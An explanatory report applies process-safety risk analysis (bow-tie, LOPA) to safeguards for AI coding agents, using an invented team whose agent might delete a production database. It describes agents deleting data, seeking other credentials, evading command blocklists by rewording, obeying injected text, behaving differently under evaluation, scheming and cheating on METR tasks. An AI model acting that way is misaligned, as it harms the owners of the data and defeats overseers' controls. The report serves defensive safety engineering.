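Some useful controls never act on the accident itself. In a bow-tie diagram, a degradation factor weakens a barrier, and a degradation control guards against that factor. Fiorentini and Marmo give the example of a firefighting system whose water pumps stop in a power cut. A backup generator keeps the pumps running but does not put out fires itself, so, like training, it is not a barrier.

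The approval prompt in Claude Code also has degradation factors. If an engineer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, the software usually saves a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt in that repository, including in future sessions. A user can also switch to the mode that skips prompts altogether, unless the organisation has disabled it in settings that individual users can't override.

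Disabling the mode that skips the approval prompt keeps the prompt in place so that an engineer can block a deletion, but it doesn't block deletions itself. It therefore belongs under the prompt on the bow-tie diagram, and a team that draws it as a second barrier counts the same protection twice.

### Safeguards that the model has to obey

Seven common safeguards could help the example team prevent or reverse a deletion. The team already has an instruction, an approval prompt and a deletion delay, and the developer has trained the model to refuse some harmful actions. The team could add a command blocklist, a sandbox and a credential with narrower permissions.

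Sklet reports that Erik Hollnagel divides barriers into four kinds, which help explain the biggest difference between these safeguards. Physical barriers, such as walls and railings, physically block the action. Functional barriers, such as the approval prompt, may be logical, like a lock, or temporal, like a waiting period. Symbolic barriers, such as warning signs, can be ignored and work only if someone interprets them and responds. Incorporeal barriers, such as rules, exist only in what people know.

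None of the seven is a physical barrier in the strict sense. The closest the team could come is a backup on a disconnected drive.

A system-prompt instruction is text that the model receives before it starts a task. It is incorporeal because it is a rule, but it also resembles a sign because the model receives its words on every run. Either way, the instruction protects nothing unless the model recognises that the database is the production one, recognises that the command would delete it, and gives the rule priority over the task. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

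The third step is hard to guarantee because language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. It can therefore follow a sentence in a support ticket instead of the team's rule. Developers can train models to favour instructions, or they can mark which text is data. David C expects such methods to reduce the risk but doubts they will ever remove it.

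Trained refusal is a clearer case of an incorporeal barrier. The developer has adjusted the model so that it tends to decline certain actions, but no settings file or other part of the deployment shows this tendency, so the team can only observe what the model does.

A missing permission blocks an action even if the model attempts it. The provider's server checks whether the credential allows the requested action. If it doesn't allow deletion, a delete command fails regardless of what the agent has read or inferred, although the agent may then look for another credential.

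### Safeguards that other software enforces

In Claude Code, a command blocklist consists of "deny" rules. The software checks these first, then the rules that require approval, then the rules that allow a command, and applies the first one that matches. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a deny rule. The software also splits up compound commands, so an agent can't hide a forbidden command behind a harmless one.

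But the rules match the text of a command, and there are many ways to write the same command. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says such a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For the example team, a rule against the cloud tool's delete command would miss a direct call to the provider's API or a setup script that contains the command. The team could block the shell entirely, but then the coding agent couldn't run the code it writes.

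The approval prompt handles unfamiliar commands better than a blocklist does. In Claude Code's manual mode, a shell command generally needs approval unless it is on a built-in list of read-only commands or the user has allowed it. Commands that the software can't fully parse also need approval. An unusual spelling that gets past a blocklist will therefore usually produce a prompt. In auto mode, however, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

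A prompt also has to show the engineer what the command would do. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator. This should help, but if the model that planned a mistaken deletion also writes the explanation, it may repeat the mistake there.

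Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to restrict access to files and the network. The user sets the limits in advance instead of approving each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both restrictions, because a compromised agent could send out secret keys if the network were unrestricted, or escape the sandbox and gain network access if files were unrestricted. Teaching slides from UT Austin show that OpenAI's Codex also has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask.

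According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's file tools and connections to outside tools run directly on the user's machine. In the example deployment, an old script in another folder contains a production token. The sandbox could stop a shell command from reading that folder, but the agent could still open the script with its built-in Read tool. That tool needs a separate permission rule, according to a University of Vermont guide. The team could also run the whole agent in an isolated environment, which would restrict its file tools too.

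A sandbox may do little to stop an agent from deleting a database if the agent's ordinary work requires access to the cloud provider. The sandbox then has to allow requests to the provider's API, and a request to delete the database goes through the same API as a request to list it.

A narrowly scoped credential makes it possible to distinguish these two requests. IMDA recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time, with no way to pass them on. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much money it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them.

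The example team could similarly issue a credential that lets the agent create and read databases but not delete them. This would protect production only after the team revoked the token in the old script.

The last of the seven, delayed deletion, is a temporal barrier in Hollnagel's sense. It works regardless of the agent's reasoning, as long as the delay applies to every way to delete and the agent doesn't have permission to shorten it.

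### The verdicts

The table below applies the five tests to one scenario. The team's agent, which needs the provider's API for its ordinary work, is repairing a faulty database table. It decides to start by deleting the whole production database, and tries to carry out the plan.

| Safeguard | Specific? | Effective? | Independent of the cause? | Dependable? | Auditable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
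| System-prompt instruction | Yes, it names production | Only if the model applies it | No, the model that made the plan has to apply it | Unknown in this deployment | The text is, but its effect needs repeated trials | Fails |
| Trained refusal | Partly, since training covers broad kinds of harm | Only if the model recognises the harm | No, for the same reason | Known at best from the developer's tests | Only through repeated trials | Fails |
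| Command blocklist | Yes | Only against the forms it matches | Yes, software applies it | Yes, for those forms | Yes | Fails on its own |
| Approval prompt | Yes | Yes, if it shows which database is at risk | Yes, if the engineer did not suggest the plan | Depends on the engineer | Yes | Passes if tests of the engineer's answers support it |
| Sandbox | Only if someone sets it up to prevent deletions | No, because the provider's API stays open | Yes, the operating system applies it | Probably | Yes | Fails here |
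| Narrowly scoped credential | Yes, if it leaves out deletion for this purpose | Yes, once no other usable token is in reach | Yes, the provider applies it | Probably | Yes | Passes after the team revokes the old token |
| Delayed deletion | Yes | Yes, if it covers every route and someone restores the data in time | Yes, if the agent can't shorten it | Depends on the alert and the engineer | Yes | Passes after the team redirects the alert |

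These are judgments about an invented deployment, and another team might judge it differently. The three safeguards that can pass may also depend on one another. The same engineer might answer the prompt and restore the data, and the same provider checks the credential and delays the deletion. The team has to determine whether the safeguards could fail together before it counts all three as barriers.

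Primatech warns that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and fail in another. The next table adds two scenarios. In one, an engineer asks the agent to delete a database but names the wrong one. In the other, text hidden in a support ticket causes the agent to send customer records to an outside server.

| Safeguard | The agent makes a flawed plan | An engineer names the wrong database | Injected text makes the agent send out records |
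|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Can pass | Fails if the same engineer answers it | Can pass if it shows what is going where |
| Sandbox | Fails, because the provider's API stays open | Fails for the same reason | Can pass if it covers every tool and blocks the outside server |
| Credential without deletion | Can pass | Can pass | Fails, because the agent only has to read the records |
| Delayed deletion | Can pass | Can pass if someone else receives the alert | Fails, because it can't recall the records |

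The approval prompt fails the independence test in the middle column because of Primatech's rule about operators. An engineer who believes the database is disposable will probably approve its deletion, no matter how clearly the prompt shows its name. Sending the prompt to a second engineer could make the approval independent of the first engineer's mistake.

Sandboxes and scoped credentials protect against different things, and their ranking nearly reverses between deletion and leakage. A team therefore won't get a useful answer by asking which is better in general.

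### Does trained behaviour count?

In both tables, a safeguard counts as stronger if it doesn't rely on the model. Some people would object that this underrates trained behaviour. Developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful actions, so the refusal is designed. They also measure how often it fails, which many teams don't do for their approval prompts.

LOPA doesn't require a safeguard to be perfect, either. Sklet reproduces an international standard's grades for automatic safety systems, the lowest of which covers systems that fail between one time in a hundred and one time in ten. If a model carried out 3% of the harmful requests in a test, its refusals would fall within that range.

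The counterargument is that the model's own error starts the scenario. Asking the same model to stop it is like relying on the operator who made the mistake to correct it, and Primatech says such a protection doesn't count.

The second argument is stronger for the flawed plan. The 3% is an average over the test requests, but the team needs to know how often the model fails to stop itself once it has concluded that deleting the database is a sensible first step. That rate could be far higher, because the mistake that produced the plan also removes the model's reason to refuse.

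A team can also count the benefit of trained refusal twice. Suppose its logs cover 10,000 tasks and contain two commands to delete the wrong database. That count already reflects the benefit of training, because trained refusal had a chance to prevent both commands and didn't. If the team multiplies two by 3% to allow for refusals, it gets 0.06 commands per 10,000 tasks, about 33 times too few.

The measurements may also be too favourable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. An agent that usually refuses to write harmful text may also still take harmful actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* cites a benchmark of 16 agents, which scored 68.4% for content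 safety but only 30.4% for behavioural safety. Newer models may well do better on both, but the gap is a reason to measure actions directly.

The same position paper argues that fine-tuning cannot certify anything that depends on information available only later. One example is whether a particular database is in production today. An agent can look this up, so training it to check first is still worthwhile, but a developer's test results can't show that the agent will find the right answer in this team's systems.

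The case against counting trained behaviour as a barrier is weaker when someone other than the model makes the mistake. If an engineer names the wrong database, the model did not cause the error and may catch it, as a colleague might. Its caution could then count as a barrier if the team measured how often the model catches mistaken requests like this one. The team still couldn't count the instruction and the trained refusal as separate barriers, because both work through the same model.

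Injected text comes from outside the model, so the scenario does not start with the model's error. But the text does harm by changing what the model does, and it may override the model's refusal in the process. Training the model to resist injected text makes this less likely, but that resistance should not count as an independent layer.

Self-correction still has value. Sklet describes a distinction from the study of human error between "internal recovery", in which an operator notices and corrects their own mistake, and "independent human recovery", in which someone else does. An agent that rereads its plan and drops the deletion has made an internal recovery. The team should account for this by using a lower frequency for the cause, but should not list self-correction as a barrier.

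A second model that reviews the agent's commands is closer to the independent colleague. But Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *AGENTWARD* that layers with similar detection logic can share a weakness, so a second model isn't automatically independent.

### What official guidance recommends

In Singapore's framework, IMDA says organisations should in general "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits". A deterministic limit follows fixed rules, so the same request always gets the same answer. IMDA gives the example of a tool that an agent shouldn't use. The organisation should set access controls so that the agent can't call the tool, or can use it only to read data, rather than tell the agent not to use it.

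IMDA also points out that people tend to write prompt-based safeguards inconsistently, whereas an organisation can define a system-level safeguard once and apply it to everyone. IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards in a prompt. An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" relies on the model to detect that it is about to delete something, and if it fails to, it won't ask for approval.

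IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules. Harmful content, for example, can take many forms, so a model may be the best tool for detecting it. Deleting a database is much easier to define, at least for the provider that carries out the deletion.

British advice is similar. In a post, David C recommends focusing on deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

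The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend constraints that agents can't override, such as deny lists and API-level safety policies, alongside instructions in the form of explicit "do-not-do" rules. Deny lists and API policies may not be equally hard to bypass. Anthropic's documentation shows that a deny list for shell commands can miss a differently worded command, while a provider that refuses deletions at its API can do so however the agent worded the command.

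## Conditions that protect without being meant to

The five tests remove every incidental condition from the example team's list of barriers, but some of those conditions still make the loss of the database less likely. An agent that finds only a staging login is safer, for the moment, than one that also finds a production login. Process engineers face the same difficulty, because leaking gas doesn't always catch fire and workers aren't always close enough for the fire to hurt them. Neither condition is a designed barrier, but a risk estimate that leaves out both can be much too high.

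### Enabling conditions and conditional modifiers

LOPA has names for two kinds of circumstance like this. An enabling condition must hold for a scenario to proceed, but is neither a failure nor a protection. A conditional modifier is a probability that affects whether a release of material or energy does harm, such as the chance that gas ignites or that someone is nearby. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, whose process-safety arm (CCPS) wrote guidelines on both, places enabling conditions among the events before the release and conditional modifiers generally among those after it.

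*Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes an eight-hour batch reaction. A loss of cooling can make it run out of control only during a critical two-hour period, so being in that period is an enabling condition. If the plant runs one batch after another, the critical period takes up a quarter of the time, but more than a quarter of cooling failures can be dangerous, because a pump that breaks before the period is still broken when it starts. If nobody has checked the pump, the operators learn of the failure from the runaway reaction. An analyst can discount the earlier failures only if something reveals them in time, such as a low-pressure alarm, and operators are not allowed to start the critical period without cooling.

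The same mistake is easy to make with an agent. Suppose an agent has written a nightly clean-up job that targets the production database by accident, and the job fails because its credential has expired. Each month, an engineer renews the credential for about three days. The job will delete the database on the first night after a renewal, so the team would be wrong to think it is dangerous only a tenth of the time. The expired credential delays the deletion, and the delay reduces the risk only if someone notices the failure and corrects the job before the next renewal.

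AIChE's example of a conditional modifier is a small building whose instruments run on nitrogen. Workers enter it several times a shift, and a leak could leave them without enough oxygen. The danger depends on factors such as the size of the hole and the pressure of the gas, so an analyst may estimate what fraction of leaks would make the air dangerous. The building's ventilation runs all the time, but only to control the temperature. If it happens to keep the air breathable after a leak, it is an incidental condition. An engineer would have no reason to consider nitrogen leaks when turning it down in winter.

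For the example team, a conditional modifier might be the chance that an analyst has a recent export of the customer records on a laptop. The export could make the loss much smaller, though it would not prevent the deletion.

### The dispute over counting them

CCPS allows analysts to count both kinds of circumstance under certain rules. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* gives the main reason, which is that some companies base their limits for tolerable risk on best estimates. If their analysts then assume that every leak ignites, they compare an inflated risk with a realistic limit, and the company may spend its safety budget on the wrong hazards. AIChE advises against using these factors when the analysts don't understand them, when there is too little data, or when the company can't keep the figures valid. A company also shouldn't use a modifier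 that its severity categories already include, because that would count the same reduction twice.

*Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, a conference paper by Chastain of Eastman Chemical, calls them "some of the most contentious factors" in LOPA. Bridges and Dowell, two of the method's originators, have opposed them for years. When CCPS proposed its guidelines around 2010, Bridges and Dowell advised against publishing them. CCPS went ahead, and Bridges joined the writing committee, mainly to insert warnings.

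Companies periodically test independent protection layers and review proposed changes to them through a formal process called management of change. Bridges and colleagues, of the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, object that enabling conditions and modifiers don't get the same upkeep. They have not yet found an operating company that does it properly. They reviewed about 200 scenarios at one large client, which had misused the modifiers for vessel rupture and for people's presence about 90% of the time, and the time-at-risk condition essentially every time.

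The client had set a very strict risk target and could reach it only by using these factors. A team that needs approval to deploy an agent has a similar incentive to count lucky conditions as safeguards. However, the figures come from a single client, and Bridges and colleagues judged misuse by their own rules, which are not entirely consistent. They give a value for the chance that someone is present at a remote site and recommend never using that chance to reduce the estimated risk, but they also suggest teaching team leaders the rules for it.

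Evidence from Britain supports this. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, operators of similar sites sent the regulator LOPA studies of what would happen if a tank overflowed. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of these studies and found that analysts had not justified their modifiers and that the values tended to be lower than expected. Some analysts had used the same fact twice, lowering both the chance that anyone would be near a fire and the chance of a death because few people worked at the site. One company claimed a fivefold reduction for staff training.

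When Chambers and colleagues multiplied the modifiers in each study, the results ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.36. The highest figure depends on a "probability" of 10, which is impossible and may be a typing error. The next highest is about 0.07, still 170 times the lowest. The sites differed, so some of this spread may be real, but all the studies covered the same kind of accident.

The two sides are closer than they seem. AIChE concedes that companies generally can't test modifiers the way they test protection layers, and it tells companies not to use modifiers if they can't maintain the figures. Bridges and colleagues accept a few factors that someone can validate in the field. They mainly disagree about how many companies can do this. Most teams that deploy agents probably have no formal change process for conditions they never listed, so they should start by leaving those conditions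 out of the calculation.

### A catalogue for agents

The table below lists seven incidental conditions that can protect an agent deployment. It applies the process-safety idea by analogy and doesn't show how often each condition has prevented harm.

| Condition | What it blocks | What would remove it | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't yet do the task | Harm that takes many steps or special skill | A better model, better tools or a larger budget | Only if someone keeps testing the task |
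| A credential is absent or has expired | Commands that need that credential | A renewal, or another credential in reach | Someone notices the renewal, but probably not what it does to the risk |
| A tool lacks a function or has a bug | One route to the harm | An update or a second tool | The release notes may mention it, but not as a danger |
| The agent doesn't know that a resource exists | Actions aimed at that resource | A file search, a log entry or a helpful colleague | Probably not |
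| The agent is slow or expensive to run | Large-scale damage before someone steps in | A faster model, a lower price or several agents at once | Yes, as an improvement |
| Someone happens to be watching | Mistakes that are slow and visible | Lunch, other work or growing trust in the agent | Only if someone asks who was watching |
| The model's reasoning happens to be readable | Hidden plans, if someone reads the reasoning | A model that writes less of it down, or a provider that hides it | Only someone who reads it regularly |

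Most of these conditions disappear because someone improves something. Suppose the cloud provider's command-line tool can't delete a database whose name contains a hyphen, and the production database has one. The provider then fixes the bug and announces the fix. An engineer on the example team who reads the announcement will welcome it, without realizing that the bug had been protecting the production database.

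An agent's ignorance protects a system only as long as the agent doesn't look around, and the agent at PocketOS did look around. An engineer could also remove this protection by writing better documentation.

Slowness offers little protection against a single deletion, which takes one command. It helps more when harm grows with time, as when an agent copies customer records one by one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributes this partly to agents needing few actions, since they often write code in one attempt.

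A token budget set to control costs can also limit what an agent can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against small company networks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the models had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, and AISI thinks they would probably do better with more. A team that raises the token budget so its agent can finish longer jobs may therefore also enable it to do something it couldn't do before.

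Relying on a person who happens to be watching is like using the risk-analysis modifier for people's presence, which Bridges and colleagues call the most misused modifier. Analysts work out what share of the day people spend in an area and treat it as the chance that they will be there when an accident happens. But the accident itself can affect who is there. In one incident, a problem at shift change drew operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from both shifts into the danger zone.

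With agents, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Engineers tend to watch the start of an unfamiliar task and leave once it seems to be going well. Even if an engineer watches for half of all working hours, the chance that anyone is watching in the fourth hour of a long job could be close to zero.

How much of a model's reasoning people can read depends on how much the model needs to write down. On hard tasks, current models usually write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a person or a monitoring program can sometimes see a harmful plan there. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 sets of test questions to measure what models can do without a chain of thought. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes, and this length has doubled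 roughly every year since 2019. Reasoning that takes a person three minutes is plenty for deciding to run a delete command, though it is not much for a complicated attack.

### Inability in developers' safety arguments

A model that can't carry out a harmful action is safe in that respect, whatever it has read or been told to do. Developers work harder to remove this inability than any other condition in the catalogue, even though it looks like the best protection, because companies sell models by promising that they can do what earlier ones couldn't.

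Developers have nevertheless based much of their case for safety on their systems' inability to cause serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes developers as "relying primarily on inability arguments" to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise sketches a case in which a model poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence is that the model stays below a set of capability limits.

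*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into steps. A red team, a group that looks for ways to misuse a system, identifies strategies that could lead to disaster if nobody restricted the model. It then designs proxy tasks, which are easier than the strategies but which a model must be able to do before it can carry them out. Developers fine-tune the model on these tasks, and it still fails them. This shows that the model can't carry out the strategies only if fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has and the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the model are. The model must also remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.

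The last premise turns a test result into a claim about the future, and a small team can easily rely on it without noticing. Suppose the example team tried an older model last year, and it gave up whenever the cloud provider refused to delete the database because a reporting copy was attached. The team concluded that the copy kept the database safe. A newer model may understand the error message, detach the copy and try again. The copy's protection depended on the older model's limits.

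By 2026, the safety argument for the most capable models could no longer depend entirely on what they were unable to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the company's three new models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so the company relies on safeguards in those areas. None of the three reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, so inability still supports the safety argument there.

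A safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The case rests partly on inability: the model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its situation to cause unacceptable harm, and it doesn't have both. According to a note, any future version of the case would probably omit this argument. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still includes "not capable of causing serious harm" in its catalogue of arguments.

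### How quickly inability lapses

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run on its own.

A model may still be able to complete a harmful task that is beyond its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails a harmful task in one test may therefore succeed on the third or fourth attempt, and it may have hundreds of attempts once deployed.

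*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how fast the horizon moves. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra wrote that the prediction already felt much too conservative, although the new estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

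AISI's results in cybersecurity are more directly relevant to harm. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then did substantially better than either trend predicted. An earlier AISI post reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

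A reassuring test result can soon become outdated. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated attacks. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A team that checks only whether the model's name has changed could miss an improvement like this.

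AISI calculates that METR's results imply the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, so a harmful task five times as long as today's agents can handle would come within range before the next annual review. The pace may also be increasing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

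A sevenfold increase is only a rough guide to when a particular task will become possible. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the doubling time more trustworthy than the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while plausible errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

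### When the tests run out

An inability argument depends on a test that the model fails, and these tests are becoming scarce. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of cyber tasks. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. METR warns that, with its older set of tasks, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models in OpenAI's system card, and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which it cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D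 World.

METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. It still concluded, presumably from other evidence, that the model could not fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. For a team deploying an agent, the low figure may also be the wrong one to use, because it counts forbidden shortcuts as failures. In deployment, an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut can still delete the production database.

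METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models still lack some abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

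Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. At 80% reliability, the horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, many long, messy jobs will remain beyond agents' abilities for longer than the charts suggest.

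This is less reassuring for an audit than for a forecast of the job market. Deleting a database is a short, well-defined task, and the agent gets immediate confirmation that the command worked. Models have improved fastest on tasks like this. A team might reasonably expect agents to take longer to become capable of a harm that requires months of judgment and cooperation with people, but it would still need its own test to show this.

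### Four ways to respond

Once a team has found an incidental condition, it can replace the condition, adopt it, accept it or decline to count it as protection. The choice depends on how bad the harm would be and how much a proper barrier would cost.

Replacing the condition means building a barrier that does the same job on purpose. The example team can revoke the old token and give the agent the credential that doesn't permit deletion, so that it no longer relies on a workspace that happens to hold no production credential. Replacement is the best response when the harm is severe and the barrier takes little work to build. Bridges and colleagues give chemical companies much the same advice, preferring that they add or improve protection layers that someone can test.

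Some conditions are worth adopting instead, which means giving them a stated function, an owner and a regular test. The reporting copy is a good candidate. The team could make the analyst who created it the owner, record that it also serves to block deletion, and regularly test it by trying to delete an empty database that has a copy. The team would also have to make sure that the agent's credential can't detach the copy. The copy would then no longer be incidental, because somebody would be maintaining it partly to prevent the harm. It would still have to pass the five tests before it counted as a barrier.

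Operators in the batch reaction example adopt the cooling as a barrier when they confirm that it works before every critical period instead of assuming it does. An engineer could similarly confirm which cloud login is saved on the machine before starting the agent. If the engineer checks only once a year, the login could be wrong for most of that year.

A team may also openly accept that it relies on a condition and monitor whether it still holds. This is often necessary when the condition is the agent's inability to do something, because a team can't maintain a model's weaknesses and may have no practical way to block every harm they prevent. The team writes down what it believes the agent can't do, who accepted the risk, and what result would end the acceptance. For example, it could hide a credential in a harmless copy of its systems and see whether the agent finds and uses it. The team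 should run the test many times, with at least the token budget that the agent has in real work. One success in 20 attempts would be enough to end the acceptance. The team should test again whenever it adopts a new model or tool, as part of its wider procedure for handling changes.

The last response is to give the condition no credit. The engineer who happens to watch the terminal can keep watching and may well prevent an accident one day, but the team plans as if nobody were there. This may overstate the risk, and AIChE's warning about misdirected safety budgets applies here too. For the production database, though, overstating the risk does little harm. The team might build one more barrier than it needs, but it could lose the database during a lunch break if it relied on the engineer.

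## Calculating the risk with and without accidental protection

Leaving every incidental condition out of the calculation gives a team a cautious estimate of how often a scenario ends in harm, and including those conditions lowers the estimate. Neither estimate is very reliable by itself, but the difference between them shows how much of the team's apparent safety comes from luck.

### The formula

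LOPA takes one scenario at a time and multiplies its parts:

```
harm per year  =  frequency of the cause (times per year)
                  × probability of each enabling condition
                  × probability of each conditional modifier
                  × probability that each counted barrier fails
```

The cause is whatever starts the scenario. An enabling condition's probability is the chance that the condition holds when the cause occurs. A conditional modifier's probability is the chance that the event does the harm in question once it has happened. Each barrier contributes its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the scenario reaches it.

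Only the first term has a unit. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) warns that analysts often enter an enabling condition as a second frequency. The result is then in "per year squared", which is meaningless here.

If several causes can lead to the same harm, the analyst calculates the frequency of harm from each one separately and adds the results. *LOPA* (King, 2015) gives an example with three causes that occur 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 times a year. All three face the same barriers, which fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and the same modifier of 0.5. The total is 0.00045 harmful events a year, or one in about 2,200 years, and the most frequent cause accounts for two-thirds of it.

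### Where plants get their values

To estimate how often a human error occurs, analysts multiply how often people do the task by the chance of getting it wrong. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British regulators and companies published in 2009 after the Buncefield explosion, gives the example of a weekly task with a 1% chance of an error. The error then occurs 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 times a year. For equipment, analysts use failure rates from the plant's own records or published tables.

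A barrier that can break without anyone noticing needs a different calculation. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives the barrier's average failure probability as roughly its failure rate times the interval between tests, divided by two. We divide by two because, on average, a fault has existed for half the interval when a test finds it. A valve that breaks once in 50 years and is tested yearly therefore has a failure probability of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01.

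The fuel storage guidance sets a minimum failure probability of 0.1 for a barrier that depends on someone answering an alarm, unless the whole arrangement meets a formal standard. Analysts often enter 0.1 without checking whether it is justified. King describes a study of a scenario that could have killed up to 16 people. The operator had only a few minutes to respond, and the site's manual listed some things to check but no action that would stop the temperature rising. King thought a failure probability of 1.0, meaning no protection, would have been more reasonable.

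Values also go out of date. Acker (2026), in *Closing the Loop From LOPA to Proof Test and Back Again*, observes that analysts typically take the frequency of a cause from a generic table and never revisit it, even though the plant soon has its own logs to check. The true frequency drifts, usually upward. Teams that deploy agents don't seem to have generic tables yet, so they need to start with their logs.

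### The double calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. The small software team has revoked the production token in the old script and redirected the alert that tells an engineer when a database disappears. It has not yet given the agent a credential that lacks permission to delete. Engineers sometimes copy a production credential into the agent's workspace to fix an urgent fault. The harm is the permanent loss of production records that the backups don't contain.

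| Term | With the lucky condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts a destructive production command | 12 times a year | 12 times a year |
| A usable credential is within reach | 1 in 20 | Always |
| Approval prompt fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Deletion delay fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Expected harm** | **0.006 a year, or one in 167 years** | **0.12 a year, or one in 8 years** |

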